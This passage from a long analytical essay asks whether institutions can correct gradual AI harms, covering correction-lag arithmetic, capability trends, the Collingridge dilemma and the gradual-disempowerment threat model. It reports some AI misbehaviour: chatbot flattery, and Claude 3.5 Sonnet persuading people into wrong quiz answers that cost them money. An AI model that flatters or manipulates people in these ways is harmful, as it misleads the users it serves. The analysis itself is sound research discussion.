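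The dispute matters for AI because economists have used Allen's figures as a warning about it. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence both that new technology impoverishes workers and that societies recover from such a shock, because Britain may never have had one. Economic historians still disagree about the cause and size of the change two centuries later.

### The cost of correcting too early

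The European Environment Agency, an advisory body of the European Union, has probably collected the most cases of late correction. Its 2001 report found that many hazards went uncontrolled for years or decades after the first warning, and some for over a century. The agency criticised the belief that serious problems will appear "in good time for corrective action", which is close to the third premise of the argument about AI. It mainly recommended long-term monitoring and a willingness to act on reasonable grounds for concern.

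A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan. It concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses had been slow to respond and sometimes obstructive.

Acting on every warning would also do harm, so the second volume includes a study of false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed governments had overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the risk was not real.

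Only four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third, the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, regulators had never acted or the critics had considered only part of the risk.

The most costly of the four was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials worried that distribution would take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several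 times more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study is evidence against the claim that such errors are widespread, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all rules. The study's definition of a false alarm is also narrow. A critical article from Cambridge Network points out that an alarm promoted by campaigners does not count unless regulators acted on it. An overly strict rule on a real but small danger does not count either. Once a government has banned something, people may also stop collecting the evidence that would show it was safe.

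For slow AI harms, which remedy a government chooses may matter as much as when it acts. A government that subsidised apprenticeships and later learned that AI had not reduced junior hiring would have wasted some money but could stop the subsidy. If it had instead banned AI from professional work, it might have lost large benefits without knowing how large they were.

### What can these cases tell us about AI?

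The six cases are famous mostly because something went badly wrong, so they over-represent slow corrections. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the 2001 report included only cases where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Few people write histories of hazards that an inspector noticed and a factory fixed within a month. Even Frances Kelsey, the American official who refused to approve thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety, became famous only because other countries had allowed it. The average lag for all harms is therefore probably much shorter than the table suggests, although slow harms are more like the cases in the table than like the quickly fixed ones.

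Survivorship bias, which Jedlička warned about, works in the other direction. It over-represents successful corrections, because only surviving societies can write their history. Even if each century had carried a one in ten chance of a harm that no society could recover from, historians alive today would find only harms that their ancestors had survived. The absence of past disasters on that scale is some evidence that they are unlikely, but less than it first appears.

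Smaller failures do appear in the record. Canada had elections, fisheries scientists and a ministry responsible for fisheries, but it did not close the cod fishery off Newfoundland until 1992, after the stock had collapsed. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the government did not formally end it until 2024, though it allowed some small-scale fishing before then. The stock is still far below its former size.

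Finally, none of these harms did much damage to the institutions that had to correct them. Asbestos did not make judges less able to weigh evidence, and CFCs did not change how diplomats negotiated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment partly as the loss of any realistic means of restoring human influence. None of the six cases involved such a loss.

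Leaded petrol is the closest parallel to AI because it impaired people's thinking. In a 2022 study, the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. American scientists still proved the damage, and judges upheld the limits on lead. This is modest evidence that institutions can withstand a small, widespread loss of mental ability. But auditors who use AI to check an AI system would rely on the kind of technology they were assessing to interpret the evidence, which the people assessing lead did not have to do.

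## Would AI leave enough time for correction?

Correction took more than a decade for most of the earlier hazards, including asbestos and leaded petrol. A delay of that length costs lives, but the argument can survive it if the harm needs fifty years to become irreversible. The third premise requires the correction lag, L, to be shorter than the time from the first possible detection, D, to the point of no return, N:

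L < N − D.

How much time this leaves depends on how the harm grows. Suppose that a harm rises each year by 2 per cent of its critical level, meaning its level at the point of no return. If people detect it after the first year, they have another 49 years. Harms that feed on themselves leave much less time, because they grow by a percentage of their current size and so double at regular intervals. For such a harm,

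N − D = T × log₂(C / d),

where T is the doubling time, C the critical level and d the level at which people can first detect the harm. The logarithm counts the doublings between d and C.

### An illustrative example

Suppose people can detect a harm once it reaches 2 per cent of its critical level. It must then grow fiftyfold to become critical, which takes 5.6 doublings. If it doubles every two years, society has 11.3 years to respond, but if it doubles every four months, society has only 1.9 years. If correction takes eight years, the remedy arrives about three years before the slower harm becomes critical, but about six years after the faster one does.

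Now suppose people cannot detect the slower harm until it reaches 10 per cent of the critical level. That leaves 6.6 years, so correction fails here too. The harm used up the other 4.6 years while it was too small for anyone to see. The table gives the years left for some other invented cases:

| First detectable at | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every year | Doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
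| 0.1% of the critical level | 19.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 11.3 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

If people can detect a harm at half the level they could before, they gain one doubling time in which to correct it. That is two years for the slowest-growing harm in the table but only four months for the fastest. To leave eight years to correct a harm that doubles every four months, statisticians would have to detect it at about one seventeen-millionth of its critical level. Better measurement can therefore leave enough time to correct a slow-growing harm, but a fast-growing one requires a quicker response or something that slows its growth.

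Even in the case where correction succeeds, the harm grows sixteenfold during the eight years of delay, from 2 to 32 per cent of the critical level. A minister who judges by the harm's size when it first appears will badly underestimate how urgent the harm is.

Nobody knows the critical level for any of AI's gradual harms. If the true level is half of what people assume, they have one doubling time less to correct the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a related problem in fisheries. The ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates. Governments that don't know how much dependence on AI they could reverse may face similar pressure, because the savings from AI come before the harms.

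*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, describes three delays that reinforce one another. After a technology comes into use, its effects take time to become visible, institutions take time to respond, and help takes time to reach the people who lost out. AI might shorten some of this, for example by searching millions of benefit decisions for a pattern, but it would do less to speed up an election or an appeal to a higher court.

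### Harms that level off

No harm can double for ever. The share of law firms that have stopped training juniors, for example, can't exceed 100 per cent, and growth usually slows well before such a limit. Some harms also create pressure to correct them. When experienced lawyers become scarce, their pay rises, which gives firms more reason to train their own.

If a harm levels off below its critical level, it never reaches a point of no return, however slowly institutions respond. If it levels off slightly above the critical level, its growth slows as it approaches that level, which gives institutions some more time. In the example, levelling off one fifth above the critical level extends the 11.3 years to about 16.

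A harm that will level off looks almost the same in its early years as one that won't, so people can't tell from two doublings in a row at what level it will stop growing.

### How fast is AI spreading?

People disagree about which speed matters for AI. Proponents of the normal-technology view think it is the speed of adoption. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to the question of impacts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan writes that "Adoption happens at human speed". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electric power, whose benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods.

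Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms were using it between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms tend to be large, so they account for 32 per cent of employment. The share of firms using AI rose to 21.8 per cent by late July and 24.6 per cent by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the survey.

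Businesses predicted this growth rather well. The working paper reports that they expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their plans had also been accurate in the first half of 2025. The survey therefore gives governments some warning of how widely firms will use AI six months later.

Longer trends are harder to follow because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it broadened the question to any business function. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first two results with the new name were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far.

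From November 2025 to early October 2026, the share of the country's firms using AI grew at a rate that would double it in about 21 months. It can double only twice more before it reaches 100%, so it must level off.

Firms could keep increasing their use of AI long after they adopt it, and adoption rates don't show how heavily each firm uses it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme and were probably keener on new technology than most. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The share of users relying on it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026.

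### How fast is AI improving?

Others expect the pace of change to depend on AI's capabilities and individuals' use of it. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, and most of them did not need an employer to approve a purchase or redesign a building before they could use it.

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and finds how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed this length doubling about every seven months since 2019, but for more recent models it has doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human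 Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length now doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend is strongest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

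The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares such charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research work than the charts suggest. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data cover only four months, but they come from real work at a company with strong reasons to use AI well.

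AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, though it was very unsure of that figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

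The formula assumes a constant doubling time, so it overestimates the time available for correction if the doublings speed up. If each doubling of the slower harm took a fifth less time than the one before, the 11.3 years would shrink to about 7, and a remedy that took eight years would come too late.

### Why harm doesn't double when capability does

AI capability, measured by time horizon, has a four-month doubling time, but the harms from AI need not grow that fast. The employment gap among young workers grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the 11 months to June 2026, and AI may have caused only part of it. At that rate, the gap would double in about 32 months. A time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown nearly sevenfold over the same 11 months.

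One way to connect the two is to think of a harm as the number of times people use AI multiplied by the average damage per use. If use doubles every T₁ months and damage per use every T₂ months, the total harm doubles every T months, where

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂.

Suppose AI use doubles every 24 months, close to the recent pace of business adoption. If the damage per use stays the same, total harm also doubles every 24 months. If the damage per use also doubles every 24 months, total harm doubles every 12 months. For total harm to double every four months, the damage per use would have to double roughly every five months. At that rate, by the time total harm had grown fiftyfold, each use would do about 26 times as much damage as at the start.

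That could happen if banks moved from using AI to draft letters to using it to decide who gets a loan. It is harder to imagine with flattery, since chatbots already flattered people a lot in 2024. Flattery could also do more harm without any improvement in AI capability if people confided in chatbots more often.

However, AI's effects can grow suddenly once its capability passes a threshold. A law firm still needs trainees if AI can do 60 per cent of their assignments without help, but it may stop hiring them when the figure reaches 95 per cent. In that case, harm would grow much more slowly than capability for years, and then could grow much faster. A calm period is therefore only weak evidence that the next few years will also be calm.

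For harms that depend on how firms organise their work, a doubling time of one to three years seems more plausible than four months. This is a rough guess, but within that range, successful correction depends heavily on how early people detect the harm. With a lag of eight years, correction succeeds if people detect the harm at 2 per cent of the critical level and it doubles no faster than every 17 months. If they detect it only at 10 per cent, it must take at least 29 months to double. If harm doubled as fast as adoption has recently, about every 21 months, correction would succeed with detection at 2 per cent but not at 10 per cent.

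### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, which Ojanen and colleagues connect to AI regulation, suggests that the lag grows the longer people wait, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as constant. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

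Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but could not have predicted air pollution or lead in petrol. Later generations knew about both, but by then the car was hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. People adapt other technologies to an established one, so changing it means changing many of them too.

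A bank that lets AI write its payment software could face the same dilemma. In the first year, its programmers still understand the whole system and could go back to writing the code themselves within weeks, but the new code passes its tests and they have no evidence of a problem. Ten years later, the bank discovers that small faults have accumulated and that none of its staff can find them without the AI. By then, shops, employers and the tax office have connected their own systems to the bank's, and its rivals have also stopped training programmers. The bank now has evidence of the problem, but repairing it would take years and require many other organisations to cooperate.

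The supplier could replace the AI model in a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. But the bank would still lack staff who understood its software.

Entrenchment therefore makes late detection worse than the example with a fixed eight-year lag suggests, because waiting for better evidence both uses up time and lengthens the lag. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that the case for firm intervention in a complex system may weaken over time. Acting early on limited information might prevent a harm that better-informed action might later be unable to stop.

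Entrenchment is also political, because people who depend on a technology will defend it. In a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, 78 per cent of small businesses that used AI said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would hurt their profits (Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026)). The Chamber lobbies for business, and owners may exaggerate, but a legislator who proposed a limit would still hear objections from many of them.

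Past efforts to control pollution went better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that industrial countries have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution since the 1970s. The United States put millions of dirty cars on the road before it began to clean them up, but controls eventually reduced the pollution. The article counts this as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

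The article also finds that control worked best where scientists already understood how the damage occurred, as with familiar pollutants. It was harder where the risk depended on how people and governments reacted to a technology, or where the technology was broad and loosely defined. The article lists AI among the loosely defined technologies, and most of the gradual harms also depend on how people react.

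### Keeping AI easy to change

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought better forecasts would not solve the dilemma. He meant decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and fix before they do much damage. Lindblom and Popper, who both influenced him, gave similar advice to proceed by small steps.

Collingridge proposed several ways to do this, which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Societies should keep alternatives available, prefer systems of many small units to a few large ones, and choose options with low fixed costs when they cannot tell how expensive a mistake would be. The bank could ask staff to maintain part of the code without AI, require a design that a rival supplier could take over, and practise working without its usual model for a week each year. The practice week would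 shorten the lag and also reveal a loss of skill long before an emergency did.

Chatbots do well by some of these standards, since a user can switch to another one in minutes. But data centres are large and expensive and need special infrastructure, which are among Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, and consumers used more because supply was plentiful, which seemed to prove the planners right. AI could follow the same pattern if companies that have paid for data centres look for more tasks to hand over to AI.

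Collingridge identified competition as another obstacle, because it can push rivals to perfect the same technology and neglect the alternatives. A bank that pays programmers to work without AI has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its customers will see no benefit unless something goes wrong.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice is of little use without some ability to predict a technology's harms. Flexibility costs money, and a company cannot judge how much is worth buying if nobody can foresee how serious the harms will be. In 1908, for instance, a carmaker could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that no one expected.

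This is a good objection to making everything easy to reverse, but it is weaker for AI than for the car in 1908. Researchers have described several ways people might come to depend on AI, so companies and governments have some idea which skills and alternatives to protect. Croy himself argues that prediction is a matter of degree, and that some of the options developers pursue should be easy to correct. The bank could follow this advice by letting AI write most of its software but keeping a simple payment system that its own staff understand and can run.

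## Could AI weaken the institutions that are meant to correct it?

The argument's fourth premise is that gradual harms leave the ability to recover from mistakes intact. A bank protects this ability by keeping a payment system its own staff can run, and democracies protect it by keeping, for example, newspapers that can investigate and voters whom governments have to heed. The gradual-disempowerment hypothesis is the most developed case against this premise.

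### Control on purpose and control by necessity

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People get some of this deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, which the paper calls explicit control. They also have implicit control, because institutions cannot run without people. For example, a government that lets its workers starve loses their taxes, whether or not anyone votes. The paper argues that people underrate implicit control because they have never lived without it.

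| | Explicit control | Implicit control | What changes if AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want | Strikes cost firms little, and households have less to spend |
| Culture | Writing, teaching, criticism | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | Ideas can spread without benefiting any person |
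| State | Votes, protests, public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments lose less by ignoring citizens |

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and most households fund their spending with wages. If AI does most of the work, households without another source of income will have less to spend, and so less influence over what firms produce.

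The paper's example from culture is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes became moody and defensive and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

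States depend on people to enforce their orders as well as to pay taxes. In February 1986 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, sent troops against rebel soldiers in Manila. Crowds blocked the road, the troops would not fire on them, and Marcos fled within days. Autonomous weapons might carry out an order to fire, and AI surveillance could help a government stop such a crowd from gathering.

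None of this abolishes elections, so a government that ignores voters can still lose office even if it no longer needs their taxes or labour. The hypothesis therefore depends on the further claim that rulers who don't need their citizens will eventually weaken the elections that constrain them.

### How one loss leads to another

The three systems can check one another. If AI weakens workers, for example, voters can make the state protect them. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies can also use their profits to shape policy and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades.

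The paper also argues that using one system to repair another can shift the burden onto the second. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay every household an income. This prevents poverty, but households now depend on a government that relies much less on them. Giving voters more direct power over the state could protect them, but it would make the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes public opinion.

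Reinforcing feedback does not always run out of control. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them k points of political influence, and that each point of political influence they lose costs them k points of economic influence. If AI first removes a points of economic influence, the total economic loss is

a + ak² + ak⁴ + … = a / (1 − k²), as long as k is less than 1.

With an initial loss of 10 points and k at 0.5, the total loss is about 13 points, so the feedback adds little. With k at 0.9 it is about 53 points, and with k at 1 or above the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think k is above zero, but they don't estimate its size, and they list the tipping points in these systems as an open research question. Their argument that the losses would become permanent is therefore weaker than their argument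 that the losses would spread.

### Have oil states escaped their citizens?

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of governments that need their citizens less. The best-known study, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences, and the pattern extended beyond the Middle East.

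Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations, which resemble the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Oil governments taxed lightly and spent generously, so citizens had less reason to demand a say. These governments could also afford larger security forces. Finally, oil made countries richer without moving many people into the industrial and office jobs where workers elsewhere had organised and pressed for democracy.

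Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other states in ways that would have made them authoritarian anyway. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in some of their results greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

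Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect had changed over time. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and then many governments nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980 oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This fits the theory, since oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

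On balance, oil has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. There is less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is one. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Thad Dunning argued that oil can stabilise democracy in unequal countries, because rich people have less to fear from voters when the state can fund itself from oil instead of taxing the rich. Most countries that lead in AI adoption are democracies, so Norway is a more relevant precedent for them than oil-rich dictatorships are.

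But even Norway needs people to staff its hospitals and its army. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that strongly supports the hypothesis, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. It argues that people have leverage because they can strike, rebel, vote or not turn up for work. If so, oil states are too mild a test, because oil replaces citizens' taxes but not their labour.

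Governments would also have less control over AI revenue than over oil revenue. They own most oil fields, but private companies own the leading AI models and could move some of their business abroad. A state that got half its revenue from five AI companies would have to listen to them, so some of the influence that citizens lost would pass to the companies' owners.

### Fewer visits to news sites

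AI may already be weakening journalism by answering questions that people used to take to news sites. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

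Google called the method flawed. The comparison does not prove that summaries caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others. But publishers report a similar trend. *Trends and Predictions 2026*, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Some of that fall may have other causes, such as changes to Google's rankings.

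Lost traffic reduces revenue more for sites that depend on advertising than for newspapers with loyal subscribers. The industry was also shrinking long before ChatGPT. Pew estimates that employment in American newspaper newsrooms fell by 57 per cent between 2008 and 2020. AI has probably made the decline worse, but nobody has measured how much of the damage it caused.

In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. Lenders apparently expected officials to manage money less well when no reporter was watching. The effect is small, but local newspapers provide the kind of routine scrutiny that might reveal a slow rise in wrongful benefit refusals.

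Other institutions have begun to respond. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over its AI summaries in September 2025. That December, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content. These cases might force Google to pay publishers or let them opt out of the summaries. But such cases are usually slow, and a newspaper that closes before a ruling may not reopen.

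### Can AI out-argue people?

AI persuasion could affect every channel of correction that relies on public opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a political issue, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had an unrelated conversation. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The human persuaders had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses.

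In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 percentage points more than the control conversation did. The other persuaders did worse:

| Persuader | Shortfall compared with unrestricted AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 4.2 |

None of the 275 people tested in those two experiments was reliably more persuasive than AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

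AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A journalist who needs an hour to check each claim would need most of a working week for one conversation with the unrestricted AI.

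In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's judgement, but a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before an election, when the effect would have little time to fade.

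Participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. The experiments did not test what happens when someone discusses politics with the same chatbot every week for years, which would be closer to a gradual harm. They also did not test opposing AI persuaders against each other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides have the best AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

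Hackenburg's team did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though these results seem to contradict it. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". Changing one's mind about a policy need not be against one's interests, and neither is giving a few pence to a charity one approves of. A fair test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, which is hard to arrange ethically.

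An earlier experiment came closer. People earned money for correct quiz answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. But the human persuaders were not trained experts, and the quiz-takers were mistaken about a fact rather than knowingly harming themselves, so the prediction still stands, strictly speaking. The broader hope behind it, that skilled people can match AI in an argument, now looks doubtful for text conversations.

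### Five channels and one shared failure

If AI weakens one of the five channels of correction (elections, journalism, courts, regulation and markets), the other four might make up for it. Suppose each channel has an independent 40 per cent chance of correcting a harm. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 92 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance of a shared failure that blocks all five at once. If c is the chance of the shared failure, p the chance that a channel works when nothing blocks it, and n the number of channels, the chance of correction is

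(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] = 0.5 × 0.92 ≈ 46 per cent.

Adding five more channels of the same quality would raise this to just under 50 per cent, whereas halving the risk of the shared failure would raise it to 69 per cent.

The chance that at least one channel works falls partly because each channel now works only 20 per cent of the time overall, but it would fall even if each were as reliable as before. Suppose each channel worked 80 per cent of the time when nothing blocked it, and so 40 per cent of the time overall. The chance that at least one worked would still be only about 50 per cent, because they would all fail together in the half of cases when they were blocked.

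The numbers are invented, and a failure that completely blocks every channel is an extreme case. A partial failure is easier to imagine. Voters, judges' clerks, inspectors and investors might all ask the same two or three AI models about the economy and miss a harm that those models describe badly.

Institutions can reduce this risk by staying different from one another. For example, an audit office could use a different AI supplier from the ministry it audits and keep some staff who can read the files themselves. AI could also strengthen the institutions that correct harms, for example by helping claimants who cannot afford a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests in negotiations that are too fast or complex for people to handle themselves. These delegates would be more reliable if they did not all run on the same model.

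### Could people keep control without doing the work?

People often control things they don't work on. Shareholders own companies whose products they could not make, and pensioners vote although they no longer work. Critics of the gradual-disempowerment hypothesis argue that everyone could have this kind of control after AI takes most jobs, if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Before approving a change, shareholders could ask their AI whether it would make them lose control, and out of self-interest reject it if so. Politicians could win votes by promising to tax AI companies. The November 2026 midterms showed that elections still constrain the industry, at least over data centres.

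One co-author replied that this was a good objection and that the paper had not addressed it directly. He said that AI which follows its designers' intentions might be enough, but he doubted that people could avoid races to the bottom, in which each company or country hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do. Another co-author pointed out that he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing. A chief executive who sees that her company is doing harm to stay competitive cannot end the harm by closing a department, because her rivals will carry on. The co-authors also expect most AI systems to serve companies and governments, which are less faithful to people's interests than they appear.

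These replies show only that ownership can become hollow. Laws can slow the process, for instance by requiring human approval for important decisions or forbidding AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues propose both kinds of rule but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

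*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes and answers a different objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans had ever been in control. He wrote that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet society rarely unites to exploit anyone. He saw no reason to expect AI systems to unite against humans, and thought "checks and balances forever" was more likely. The commentary replies that competition could disempower humans without such an alliance, because owners who insisted on approving every decision would lose to owners who let their AI act alone. It adds that checks and balances between AI systems might not protect humans, just as those between humans do not protect monkeys.

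This answers Cowen's point about collusion, but the comparison with monkeys is circular. Monkeys never owned the economy or wrote its laws, whereas people start with both advantages, and the dispute is over whether they would give them up.

### A few people in charge, or a revolt

Many critics think AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. Kulveit and colleagues note that the English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They use this example to show that owning capital does not guarantee lasting control, but it also fits the critics' view, because the power passed to other people rather than to machines. One co-author conceded that the paper perhaps should have covered deliberate power grabs. He added that when change is slow, it is hard to distinguish seizing power from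 growing fast enough to survive.

The two outcomes could be equally bad for most citizens, who would lose the power to correct harms in either case. But the chances of preventing them differ. Competition authorities or voters can act more easily against a few powerful, identifiable owners than against a trend that nobody directs, although the owners would deliberately defend their position.

People who are losing influence might revolt before they have lost it all, as Jedlička expects. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain them, but that depends partly on whom AI replaces first. If office workers lose their jobs while the state still relies on human police and soldiers, protesters will have some leverage, because the police and soldiers can refuse orders, as they did in Manila. Surveillance could weaken that leverage before robots are capable of replacing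 the police, because finding a protest's organisers takes only software and access to their messages.
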